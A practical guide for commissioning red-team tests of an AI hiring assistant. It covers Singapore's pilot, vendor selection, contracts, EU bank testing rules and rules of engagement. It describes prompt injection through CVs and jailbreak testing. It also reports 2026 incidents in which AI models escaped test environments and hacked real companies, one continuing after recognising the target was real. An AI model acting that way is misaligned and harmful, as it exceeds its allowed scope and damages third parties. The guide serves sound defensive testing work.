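This was general testing. The account describes no attempt to hide an instruction in a medical report or to extract another patient's details, so a hospital that wanted to know how the system would handle attackers would have needed a separate test.

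### A bank that kept its tool to itself

Standard Chartered has a tool that drafts emails for its relationship managers to send to wealth-management clients. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) reports that PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, tested it. The bank matched its existing list of risks to the pilot's categories and chose breaches of internal policy and damage to trust or reputation as the two risks to test. Data leaks and malicious use were on the list but outside the scope of the test.

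PwC then measured six qualities of the drafts, including accuracy, completeness and "robustness". It used "robustness" to mean that the tool produced similar drafts when given the same input several times. A security tester would probably use the word to mean resistance to attack, so a buyer should ask for a definition of every measure in a proposal.

The bank gave PwC the tool's instructions, some email templates, extracts from its market commentary and data on 20 invented customers. It generated the drafts in its own environment and passed them to PwC. This arrangement protected the bank's systems and was good enough for scoring drafts. It would severely limit a red-team engagement, because testers cannot explore a system by hand if they have to wait for someone else to send each input.

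PwC expected to spend about 520 hours and the bank about 100. Language model charges came to a few hundred dollars, so nearly all the cost was people's time. PwC spent much of its effort turning the bank's requirements into instructions for automated graders. Human experts then checked the graders' decisions on a sample of drafts.

The longest delay may have come before any testing. Both organisations are heavily regulated and needed "a considerable amount of time" for internal risk reviews and contracts. PwC also tried unusual customer profiles but labelled these tests "non-adversarial". The bank bought a thorough quality check. A first-time buyer could easily spend 520 hours of a supplier's time on the same kind of check while believing it had paid for a red team.

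### The pairings that included attacks

The foundation's main report counts seven applications with adversarial red teaming. That count is uncertain because one of the four bars in the chart has a label that belongs to a different chart.

One example is CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that uses an AI agent to check suspicious messages people send in over WhatsApp. Its organisers feared that scammers would alter their messages slightly so that the agent called them genuine. The British firm Advai tested the service with 450 ready-made attack prompts, then 386 written by people, and finally 380 variations produced by a language model. The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that the ready-made prompts were a poor guide to how well CheckMate resisted attack. The service accepts only single messages and reviews its inputs and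 outputs, and a standard set of prompts does not account for such defences. Advai could improve its attacks because it knew how each step of the agent passed work to the next.

Changi Airport had two firms test its chatbot for travellers. PRISM Eval used automated tools to send about 27,000 hostile prompts, while Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic to look for invented answers, toxic language and needless refusals. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) notes that PRISM Eval's tool was designed largely to test bare models and needed more techniques for complete applications. PRISM Eval also upgraded its platform in the middle of the test, which broke the scripts already written for it.

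| Pairing | Deployer's hours | Testers' hours | Adversarial? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Changi General Hospital and SoftServe | About 30 for both | (included) | No |
| Standard Chartered and PwC | About 100 | About 520 | No |
| CheckMate and Advai | Not counted | 137 | Yes |
| Changi Airport and PRISM Eval | About 50, plus a developer's week | About 50 | Yes |

In the last two rows, human evaluation took 115 of Advai's 137 hours, whereas PRISM Eval's 50 hours went largely on setting up, running and reporting an automated test. Two quotes for "red teaming" could differ just as much, so the buyer should ask how many hours a person will spend attacking the system and reading its replies.

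### A hiring assistant in the successor programme

IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme that began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The foundation's event summary, *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World*, lists tests that participants have presented, including those of a supermarket group's chatbot and of AI agents for a property company. The haulage company would learn most from the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, which describes a product that scores CVs and interviews applicants by chat.

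impress.ai, which makes the hiring assistant, worked with the testing firm Asenion. Asenion attacked the chat interviewer with prepared and newly generated prompts, some over several turns. It tested the scoring features for bias by running invented CVs through them and comparing the results by race, gender and the two combined. The account does not describe any attacks on the CV scorer, such as hiding an instruction in a CV to give it a high score. An employer who read that the assistant had passed adversarial tests could wrongly assume that they included this attack, the most obvious one.

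Within each category of risk, Asenion stopped as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%. That takes 299 attacks in a row without a success, since

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and it covers only the kinds of attack the tool sends. A real attacker may use others. Stopping at the first success makes sense when the owner is deciding whether to release the product. In a first engagement, the owner wants to know what to repair, so it would be better to record the success and look for other weaknesses.

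The two companies met every week for four months. The maker spent about 100 hours. Asenion spent about 120, a third of them on configuration and connecting its tools. The chat interviewer had no test interface and could be reached only by logging in, so the companies had to write special code and found it difficult to restart conversations for repeat tests. The haulage company's engineer should therefore build and try out the test access before the first paid day.

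These accounts also suggest how much of its own staff time a buyer needs for an outside test. The bank and impress.ai each spent about 100 hours, and the airport's side spent about 90 if the developer's week was 40 hours. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a company that budgets only for the supplier's fee will probably have too few staff available when testing starts.

### Staff, an outside firm or both

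The pilot required outside testers, but they depended heavily on the organisations they tested. The hospital supplied correct answers and the bank supplied its tool's instructions. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian clients, wrote prompts on cultural, racial and religious subjects. It was better placed than its tester, AIDX, to know what would offend people in Malaysia. AIDX then applied ten attack methods to the prompts, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) explains.

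The table compares the three arrangements for a first engagement. Its judgements are partly inference, because nobody in the pilot tested the same system in all three ways.

| | Staff only | Outside firm only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Good from the start, but staff may share the builders' assumptions | Poor at first; testers spend paid time learning | Good, if the engineer is available every day |
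| Independence | Weak if testers answer to the system owner | Stronger, though the firm may want more work | Stronger if the outsider writes the findings |
| Skill | Usually strong on the field, weak on attacks | Strong on attacks if well chosen, weak on the field | Can cover both |
| Confidentiality | Data stays inside | Data and findings may leave | Data can stay inside if outsiders use the company's test copy |
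| Cost | Staff time and training | A fee, plus staff time for access | A fee and more staff time |
| What the organisation learns | Most, if staff know how to test | Mainly what is in the report | The findings and some of the method |

Independence deserves more thought than the choice between employees and outsiders suggests. An employee may hesitate to report a serious failure in a manager's project a week before launch, and colleagues may press for a milder description. A contractor has no career in the company to protect but may hope for another contract from the same manager. Contractors also leave when the test ends, so they may never find out whether anyone repaired what they found. Both kinds of tester need a route to someone senior to the system owner. (European rules for banks go further and set formal conditions for testers' independence.)

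Asenion and impress.ai have turned their test into a continuing partnership, and impress.ai has trained its whole organisation with Asenion's materials. This could well make the product safer, but the longer a firm advises on how to build a system, the more its tests become checks of its own advice. The haulage company could reasonably use the same firm for the engagement and the retest, because that firm already knows the attacks, and then have a different firm test the assistant the following year.

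Staff-only testing would be reasonable if the company already employed security testers who did not report to the assistant's owner. It would also suit the rehearsal on the staff handbook chatbot. Staff could start with IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which explains what good benchmark tests and red teaming look like. IMDA is gradually adding the kit's recommended tests to Project Moonshot, a free toolkit.

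The mixed arrangement is the best choice for the assistant. The company should hire an outside security tester and use its own recruiters and engineer for the rest of the team. The tester should lead the attacks and write the findings. The system owner may correct factual errors and add comments but should not be able to remove a finding. The engineer should watch some of the attacks so that the company can repeat them after the tester leaves.

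### How to choose a provider

A buyer who has never run a test will find it hard to recognise a good tester. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes buyers who can't tell whether a supplier can test how a real system behaves or can only run a package of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules.

In February 2026 OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which lists good signs and warning signs for both consultants and automated tools. Its main warning is against "jailbreak-only" testing. OWASP wants buyers to look for a realistic view of who might attack and how, rigorous evaluation, good tools and proper governance. The questions below apply those criteria to the CV-screening assistant, drawing on experience from the pilot and its successor.

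| Question for the provider | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack our assistant, and through which part? | Mentions applicants and the files they upload | Offers the same list of jailbreaks to every client |
| What did you test in your last project besides the model? | Describes filters, document access and user accounts | Talks only about the model's refusals |
| How do you decide that an output is a failure? | Has people check both flagged and passed outputs | Quotes a percentage without a checked sample |
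| What could your test miss? | Names untested scenarios and the number of attempts | Promises that the system will be safe |
| Who will do the work? | Names the testers and lets you speak to them | Can introduce only a salesperson |
| What else might you sell us afterwards? | Lists its products and any ties to our suppliers | Makes repairs depend on buying its own product |

Buyers should also check the numbers in a sales pitch. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is

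$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. One mistake in an article does not make a firm a poor tester, but a provider should be able to explain a calculation like this when asked and correct it if it is wrong.

OWASP distinguishes simple systems, such as chatbots and applications that retrieve documents, from advanced ones, in which agents use tools or work together. For a chatbot, the provider should be able to hold long conversations, plant hostile text in documents and check whether users can see files they shouldn't. For an agent, the provider must also follow each step from the first input to the final action, check what every tool is allowed to do, and reset the system between attempts because earlier messages affect later ones. If the haulage company later tests its invoice agent, it should ask providers how they would check, without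 moving real money, whether a forged invoice triggers a payment, and rule out any that can't answer.

The company can learn more about bidders from a short exercise than from their brochures. It could give each bidder a one-page description of the assistant and an invented CV, and ask for three attack scenarios. The recruiters and the engineer can then judge which scenarios could really happen.

Singapore also plans to accredit testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation expected to open its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in the third quarter of 2026. Assessors will look at a firm's technical competence, finances and capacity, among other things, and accreditation will last 12 months. The foundation stresses that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system an accredited firm has tested, so a buyer would still need to ask the questions above.

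### What to put in the contract

Singapore's pilot suggests adding some details to the contract terms that Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends. The company's lawyer should adapt the terms to local law and advise early on whether legal privilege could protect the report.

- **Data.** List the data that testers may see, where they may store it and when they must delete it. Name every outside AI service that may receive it, because an automated grader may send applicants' details to another company's model. In the pilot, ten firms used their own testing platforms, and installing them inside the client's network was difficult in the time available.
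- **Subcontracting.** Name the people who will do the work, and forbid the firm to replace them or pass work on without written consent.
- **Liability.** Decide who pays if testing damages the system, exposes personal data or harms a supplier. Protect testers who stay within the rules of engagement. State who may rely on the report, too: in their published account, PwC and Standard Chartered accept no liability to anyone else who uses it.
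- **Ownership of test material.** The firm can keep its general tools and attack library. The company should own the invented CVs, logs and findings, and have a permanent right to reuse every input that exposed a weakness. Otherwise it may have to hire the same firm just to check its repairs.
- **Confidentiality and publication.** Some testers in the pilot worried about publishing too much about their own methods or about the internal design of the applications they tested. Agree on what each side may publish, and when.
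- **Changes during the test.** Require the firm to keep its tools and graders unchanged, or to record each change and rerun any affected tests.
- **Retest.** Fix the price and the latest date before the first test begins, while the company can still choose another firm.

The company should send these terms to bidders while the engineer is still preparing the test copy. Standard Chartered and PwC could not formally begin testing until their contracts and risk reviews were finished. A small company that books its recruiters for a fixed week could lose that week if the contract is still unsigned.

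## How long to test: the European rules for banks

The haulage company's contract also has to state how long the testers will work. The EU AI Act contains no guidance on this because it doesn't require red-teaming of high-risk systems. For large banks and some other financial firms, EU law requires red-team tests to include at least twelve weeks of active attacks. A supplier might well quote that figure to a first-time buyer, but most of the reasons for it have little to do with testing a copy of one AI system.

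### From the first notice to the repair plan

The minimum comes from the rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Articles 26 and 27 require certain firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers likely to target that firm, and they attack the live systems behind its critical functions. An AI system is part of the test only if it supports one of those functions.

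The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard, sets out the details. It covers the most important banks and the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues, among others, though the authority in charge can exempt a firm whose size or risks don't justify a test. The *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guidance for such tests, gives a fuller calendar.

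| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm sets up a small control team, chooses what to test and hires the testers | Up to 6 months; first papers due within 3 |
| Threat intelligence | A separate provider studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | 4–6 weeks |
| Attack plan | The testers work out how to carry out at least three scenarios | 2–3 weeks |
| Active testing | The testers attack the live systems | At least 12 weeks |
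| Reports and replay | The testers report within 4 weeks; within 10, the defenders report and both sides go through the attacks again | Up to 10 weeks |
| Authority's check | The authority checks that both reports are complete | No fixed time |
| Summary and repair plan | The firm summarises the findings and says who will repair what, and by when | Up to 8 weeks |

The times for threat intelligence and the attack plan are the ECB's estimates, and the others are legal limits. A firm that used all the time allowed and ran active attacks for the minimum twelve weeks would need 62 to 65 weeks, plus the authority's check. The attacks would take up less than a fifth of that time.

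The Commission bases the twelve weeks on experience with earlier tests under the ECB's framework. It gives no figures on how many weaknesses testers found each week, so the number is a judgement by people who have run such tests. AFME, a lobby group for banks, objected that the draft standard's time limits were too rigid, especially for the red-team phase, because firms would have no discretion when something unexpected caused a delay. The final standard still has a fixed minimum.

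### Who may carry out a bank test

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Their employer must supply five references and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. In exceptional cases a bank can hire testers who don't meet these requirements, but it must reduce the extra risk and record how it did so.

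Employees may do the testing if the authority approves and has checked that the firm has enough people and has avoided conflicts of interest. The European Commission requires a lead tester and at least two others, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past twelve months. This presumably stops firms from hiring people just for the test. The threat intelligence must still come from an outside provider, and every third test must use external testers. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The significant banks that the ECB supervises may use only external testers.

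By that standard, the haulage company's mixed team would be internal. The company has no such regulator to satisfy, but including one outsider still doesn't make a team independent. This is another reason to stop the system owner from removing findings.

The experience requirement needs more adjustment. Few testers have five years' experience attacking language-model applications, because ChatGPT is less than four years old. The company would do better to ask for several years in security testing and a few completed tests of AI applications.

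### Why these tests take so long

Keeping the test secret probably takes up much of the time. The firm's defenders, or blue team, must not know about the test, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert. The testers therefore have to avoid detection, and only the control team can help them. If they get stuck, it may give them a "leg-up", such as an account or access to the internal network. *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a blog series by the testing firm Securify, says this is awkward when the control team can't tell IT staff why it needs the access. Securify recommends leaving several weeks between the intelligence report and the first attacks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says that if secrecy is breached, a bank can lose the certificate it needs to show that it has done the test.

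Testing on live systems adds work because a mistake could crash a payment service or corrupt real data. The control team therefore assesses the risks beforehand and reviews them throughout. The testers report at least once a week, and afterwards they must remove every tool and hidden entry point they installed.

Gathering intelligence on real attackers takes another month or more. The provider looks for leaked passwords, software with known flaws, employee posts that reveal useful information, and groups that might attack this firm. The provider's scenarios must cover loss of service, corrupted data and leaked secrets.

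The testers also have much more to do than in a test of one application. They have to enter the organisation, move through its systems, reach agreed targets and get out again. The Commission contrasts this with conventional penetration tests, which often cover a single system in isolation.

| Reason for the length | Does it apply to a first test of the CV-screening assistant? |
|---|---|
| Defenders must not know | No, because the engineer and recruiters are part of the team |
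| Systems are live | Very little, if the testers work on a copy |
| Testers need intelligence on real attackers | On a small scale: recruiters can list the tricks that applicants already use |
| The attack crosses a whole organisation | No, only the path from the application form to the recruiter's screen |
| Testers may get stuck | Yes |

Secrecy would matter if the company wanted to know whether recruiters notice a manipulated CV during their normal work. It could test that separately, with recruiters who had not helped to plan the engagement.

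The company should adopt the banks' practice of giving a leg-up, which is help for testers who get stuck. If the tester spends two days failing to get a hostile CV past the upload filter, the engineer could place the file directly where the assistant reads it, so that the tester can find out what happens next. The report has to mention the help, since an outside applicant would still have to get past the filter. The ECB requires testers to log every leg-up, and it also finds that firms gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. That information is easy to share when the test runs on a copy of the system and nobody has to keep it secret.

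### Published lengths for AI engagements

HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes a service in which the company recruits freelance security researchers to attack a client's AI system. Testing lasts 15 or 30 days, plus about a week each for scoping and the report. HackerOne recommends using a test environment where possible and wants clients to give the researchers diagrams, model versions and details of existing safeguards. A bank test allows neither a separate environment nor openness with staff, which may explain part of the difference in length. The page is evidence only of what HackerOne sells, and it does not compare what clients learn in 15 days and in 30.

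The examples from Singapore are first-hand but measure something else. In the table, eight hours of work count as one person-day.

| Test | Elapsed time | Active testing | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank test under DORA | Over a year, if the firm uses all the time allowed | At least 12 weeks | No fixed amount |
| HackerOne's service | About 4 or 6 weeks, counting in calendar days | 15 or 30 days | Not stated |
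| Many pairings in Singapore's pilot | 2–4 weeks | Not reported separately | About 6–13 person-days |
| Asenion's test of the hiring assistant | 4 months | Not reported separately | About 28 person-days for both companies |

Asenion's test took far more calendar time than a typical pairing in the pilot, but only two to four times as much work. It is unclear whether HackerOne's 15 or 30 days are working days. If they are, the whole engagement takes about five or eight weeks. These examples don't establish a norm, since Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks in past exercises.

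### Elapsed weeks, testing days and person-days

Elapsed weeks run from the agreed start to the final report. Testing days are the days on which someone attacks the system. Person-days are the total working days of everyone involved, so two people working for three days use six person-days.

To see how far these measures differ, suppose two testers attack the housing association's chatbot full-time for two weeks. One of them also spends four days planning beforehand and four days writing the report afterwards. The association's engineer, a housing officer and the system owner help throughout.

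| Stage | Elapsed time | Testers' person-days | Association's person-days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning and access | 2 weeks | 4 | 3 |
| Testing | 2 weeks | 20 | 7 |
| Report and review | 2 weeks | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6 weeks** | **28** | **12** |

This engagement lasts six weeks, includes ten days of testing and takes 40 person-days of work. One supplier could advertise six weeks and another ten days for the same service. Authorities count calendar days when they certify a bank test, so testing that ran from a Monday to the Friday of the following week would count as 12 days.

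The opposite mistake is more expensive. A "ten-day test" by one person who works only in the afternoons provides five person-days, a quarter of what the association's two testers provide. HackerOne recommends paying researchers according to the severity of what they report, but it doesn't state how many take part or how many hours they work. A buyer would have to ask for both numbers to compare its 30 days with another firm's quote.

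Twelve weeks is also a poor measure of how much work a bank test involves. It contains 60 working days, so three testers would work 180 person-days if they were full-time but only 72 if each worked two days a week. The standard doesn't specify whether testers should work full-time or part-time.

Person-days can mislead too, because they aren't interchangeable. Twenty testers could supply the association's 20 person-days of attacks in one day, but they wouldn't have time to think over an odd reply or wait for the engineer to explain a log. One tester working for 20 days would have time for both, but no colleague with different ideas. Software that runs overnight adds attempts without adding person-days, except for the time someone takes to read the results.

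A quotation should therefore give all three measures, with the testers' time separate from the client's. For the testing stage, it should also give the number of people who will attack the system each day.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is a fixed end, as in a time box. It protects the budget and lets the company book its recruiters. (The twelve weeks for banks work the other way, as a minimum. The testers, the intelligence provider, the control team and the authority's test managers then agree on when to finish.)

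A fixed end date can make a test look longer than it was. If the tester's account doesn't work for the first three days of a ten-day test, only seven days of testing remain, but the report may still list ten. The contract should count only days with working access, or at least require a record of the days lost. The test may also end when the tester is one step from a serious result, and managers could then take "not achieved" to mean "not possible".

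Another rule is to stop once the testers have tried everything on an agreed coverage list. This prevents them from spending the whole engagement on one interesting weakness. However, testers may tick off an item after only a few attempts at an attack that works occasionally. The list also covers only what its writers thought of. In the Japanese trial, a team that stopped at the end of its prepared list would have missed the leak of hidden instructions.

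A good coverage list therefore gives the number of attempts and marks what nobody tried. The European Commission similarly requires banks' testers to report the targets they didn't reach and the attack paths that failed. The certificate must also name any critical function in scope that the testers didn't test.

Stopping when new findings dry up sounds more scientific, because it responds to the results. But findings can dry up because the testers are tired, have run out of ideas or are halfway through a long attack that will produce nothing until its last step. Chance alone can also cause a quiet spell. Suppose three weaknesses remain and each independently has a 10% chance of coming to light on any day. The probability of two days without a finding is

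$$(1-0.1)^{3\times 2}\approx 53\%$$

A team that stopped after two days without a new finding would probably miss all three. Even five such days in a row would happen about 21% of the time. The rule also depends on how testers count findings. If they split one weakness into several, the test appears productive for longer.

After the attacks, the testers and defenders hold a joint exercise to explore weaknesses and alternative attacks. The EU kept this exercise compulsory in its final standard. During drafting, FIA (2024), a trade body for the futures industry, had proposed letting firms skip it when the testers had found few weaknesses and nobody expected it to be useful. That would save time at a well-defended firm, but testers may also find few weaknesses because they got stuck, and the exercise can cover what they were unable to test.

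For a first engagement, the safest combination is a fixed end and a short list of scenarios that the testers must cover. If a scenario stops producing new findings, the tester can then move to the next one or ask the engineer for a leg-up, without ending the whole test. On the last day, the company should ask the tester what more the team could have achieved with more time and resources, a question the ECB includes in its replay exercise. If the tester can name an unfinished attack and estimate what it needs, the company has a specific reason to pay for another day or two.

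## Keeping a test inside its limits: the breaches of 2026

A fixed end date limits how long testers can attack, but it doesn't keep their attacks on the right system. In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests, mostly because a test environment that should have been sealed had a working internet connection. The haulage company's test would be far smaller, but its staff and testers could make the same mistake, so they should guard against it in the rules of engagement.

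### How Claude left the exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which its Claude models had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, provided the environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. The machines could actually reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

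In the most serious breach, the invented target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

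In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

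On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 earlier runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. No alarm had revealed them, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing.

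Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so spot checks would have been little use. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. A test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI (2026) described a few days later, suggests that this view may be too hopeful. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which networks to attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Some agents still went outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used an access token that another developer's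 agent had left exposed.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

Meta and Google had also used Irregular. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. According to *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (Hindustan Times), the Gemini model guessed a password at a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It got into two other companies' systems with credentials it had found in public repositories.

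| Test | Testers' belief | Actual connection | How the breach came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access | Open internet | Anthropic searched old records | Anthropic promised more monitoring and stricter supplier checks |
| Meta | No open internet access | Open internet | Irregular told Meta | Irregular corrected the fault; Meta promised a full account |
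| Google | Gemini was working inside a simulation | Open internet | Irregular told the developers in late July; a newspaper told the public | Irregular changed its testing processes |
| AISI | Agents would attack only the simulated network | Internet access, switched on deliberately | Monitoring detected unusual data transfers | AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests |

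Gemini entered three companies' systems before stopping, which Google said it did by itself in each case. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. A model that stops itself after breaking in may limit the damage, but the test has already gone beyond its limits.

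Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had checked the fictional name but missed the real domain, which was little known. The firm traces the problem to one test scenario, whereas Anthropic counts three. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm didn't give the total number of incidents. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, although the firm maintains that some realistic tests need it.

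The 2026 tests were unusual because the developers had removed some of the normal safeguards to measure how well their most capable models could hack. In the haulage company's engagement, a person does most of the attacking and the AI system is the target. The risk is closest to the 2026 cases if the tester uses an AI agent to carry out attacks, or if the company later tests its invoice agent.

The underlying error is much more common, because each side can easily assume the other has closed a connection. Suppose the engineer copies the CV-screening assistant along with its link to the company's email system. The tester submits 300 hostile applications using made-up email addresses, and the company sends 300 rejections, some to real people who never applied.

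### Matching the Australian measures to the failures

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance on this problem, *Securing AI testing environments*, in November 2026. It is for organisations that test AI's hacking abilities or plan to use AI in cyber defence. It mainly covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. An ordinary chatbot test carries less risk, but the guidance's four main measures are still useful.

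| Measure | Failure in 2026 | Use in the CV-screening test |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access | Nobody had checked every route to the internet | The engineer and tester trace every connection from the test copy |
| Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke | An agent at AISI reused an exposed access token | Test accounts work only on the copy and expire on the last day |
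| Test the emergency shutdown | AISI contained its incident about an hour after detecting it; Irregular's runs continued because nobody knew there was anything to stop | The company rehearses a stop before testing begins |
| Repair weaknesses and learn from incidents | The same fault affected several developers' tests | The team records near misses and checks the limits again after every change |

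The directorate also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's case illustrates the risk, since the prompt described a sealed environment that didn't exist.

The four measures work only if someone is watching. A shutdown procedure would not have helped Anthropic in April, when neither company knew about the breach. American agencies address monitoring more explicitly in ten voluntary practices published in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to send an agent's permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway and to have a shutdown policy for when the monitoring fails.

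### Rules of engagement for a first test

The rules should identify each permitted target by its exact address, version and account, because two organisations can share a name. Everything else is out of bounds unless the system owner and the tester add it in writing. The invented CVs used as test data should have email and web addresses from the domains reserved for testing, which nobody can register. Irregular now plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because people constantly create new domains.

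The engineer should block all outgoing network connections except the necessary ones. The company cannot seal the copy completely because the assistant needs to reach its language model, which runs on the supplier's computers. Before the first testing day, with the tester watching, the engineer should use the copy to try to contact one of the company's own outside servers and send an email to a company address. Both attempts should fail. The engineer and tester should repeat the check after any change to the setup.

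The team should use only test accounts and invented applicants. If a real applicant's details appear, the tester should stop, keep only what is needed to prove the problem, and call the company's data protection contact.

A spending cap limits how much a runaway script can spend. A script that sends one application a second, at one cent each, will cost €864 a day. A cap of €100 a day would stop it after 10,000 applications, in under three hours. The cap should cut off the service rather than just send an email alert, which may go unread overnight. Agents should also be barred from using working payment methods. During the malicious software incident, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed.

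Live monitoring is difficult because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, so ordinary security software raises alarms about permitted attacks. It is easier to monitor the boundary of the test, where any attempt to reach an address outside the permitted list should raise an alarm, whatever its purpose. AISI's monitoring found a breach three days after the evaluation began, compared with about three months for Anthropic's earliest incident.

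One named person must be able to stop the test without asking anyone's permission, and a deputy should cover absences. In the haulage company this could be the head of IT, provided that the assistant's owner reports to someone else. The tester may stop at any time too, but should not be the only person with that power. The rules should require a stop in these cases:

- an attack reaches a system or person outside the agreed limits
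- real personal data appear
- the monitoring fails
- a live service slows down or stops
- nobody can explain what a tool or agent is doing

The American agencies define an incident more narrowly. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they treat an action that results from a prompt injection as "instructed", so it doesn't count as an agent departing from its task. A red team causes such actions on purpose, so the company should stop testing whenever the assistant crosses a limit, even if the tester's own injection caused it. Testing should resume only after the engineer has repeated the network check and the named person has agreed.

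Even after the model supplier and the hosting firm have given permission, the company should send them the test dates, the accounts involved, the types of attack and a phone number that someone will answer. Otherwise, either may mistake the test for a real attack and close the account. The rules should also state who will call any outsider affected by a mistake, and require that call on the same day. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday.

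Finally, the tester should save the network settings, software versions and scope for each day, because without these records a supplier would have to guess which clients' tests a faulty setup had affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends asking whether a supplier could identify those tests if it discovered the fault three months later.

### Which rules a chatbot needs

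Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* points out that a successful attack on a chatbot usually produces words. An agent, however, can change files or contact outside services before anyone reads its output. All seven subjects in the table apply to both chatbots and agents, but an agent also needs the rules in the last column, whether it is under test or used by the tester as a tool.

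| Subject | Rule for any chatbot | Additional rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | List the version, address and accounts | List every tool and what each may change |
| Network | Allow only the document store and model supplier | Send all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway |
| Accounts and data | Use test accounts and invented records | Give each tool its own short-lived credentials |
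| Spending | Cap model charges | Replace payment services with imitations |
| Monitoring | Set alarms for outside connections and check the logs daily | Have someone watch whenever the agent runs |
| Stopping | Be able to close the test accounts | Be able to cut the network and revoke every credential within minutes |
| Notice | Tell the model supplier and host | Tell the operator of every connected service |

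The CV-screening assistant's model only rates applicants, but the software around it may send emails or update recruitment records. The company should either remove those connections from the test copy or apply the agent rules to them. A simple script can run overnight against a copy without such connections, with only the spending cap and boundary alarm in place, but an attack agent should run only while someone is watching.

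### Protecting the testers

The rules of engagement should protect the people taking part in the test as well as those outside it. Before testers and recruiters agree to take part, the company should tell them what they may have to read. It should also offer breaks and mental health support, which Microsoft's team considers important. Anyone should be able to refuse a scenario without giving a reason or losing pay.

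In the CV-screening test, the worst outputs will probably be racist or sexist comments about invented applicants. Managers should ask for volunteers to review these comments, rather than assign them to a recruiter from the group under attack because they think she will judge them best. She may have heard the same remarks about herself. The tester can label distressing outputs before sending them to anyone, and the recruiters can read them in short sessions with a colleague available. An hour at a time is a cautious starting limit, though some people will want less.

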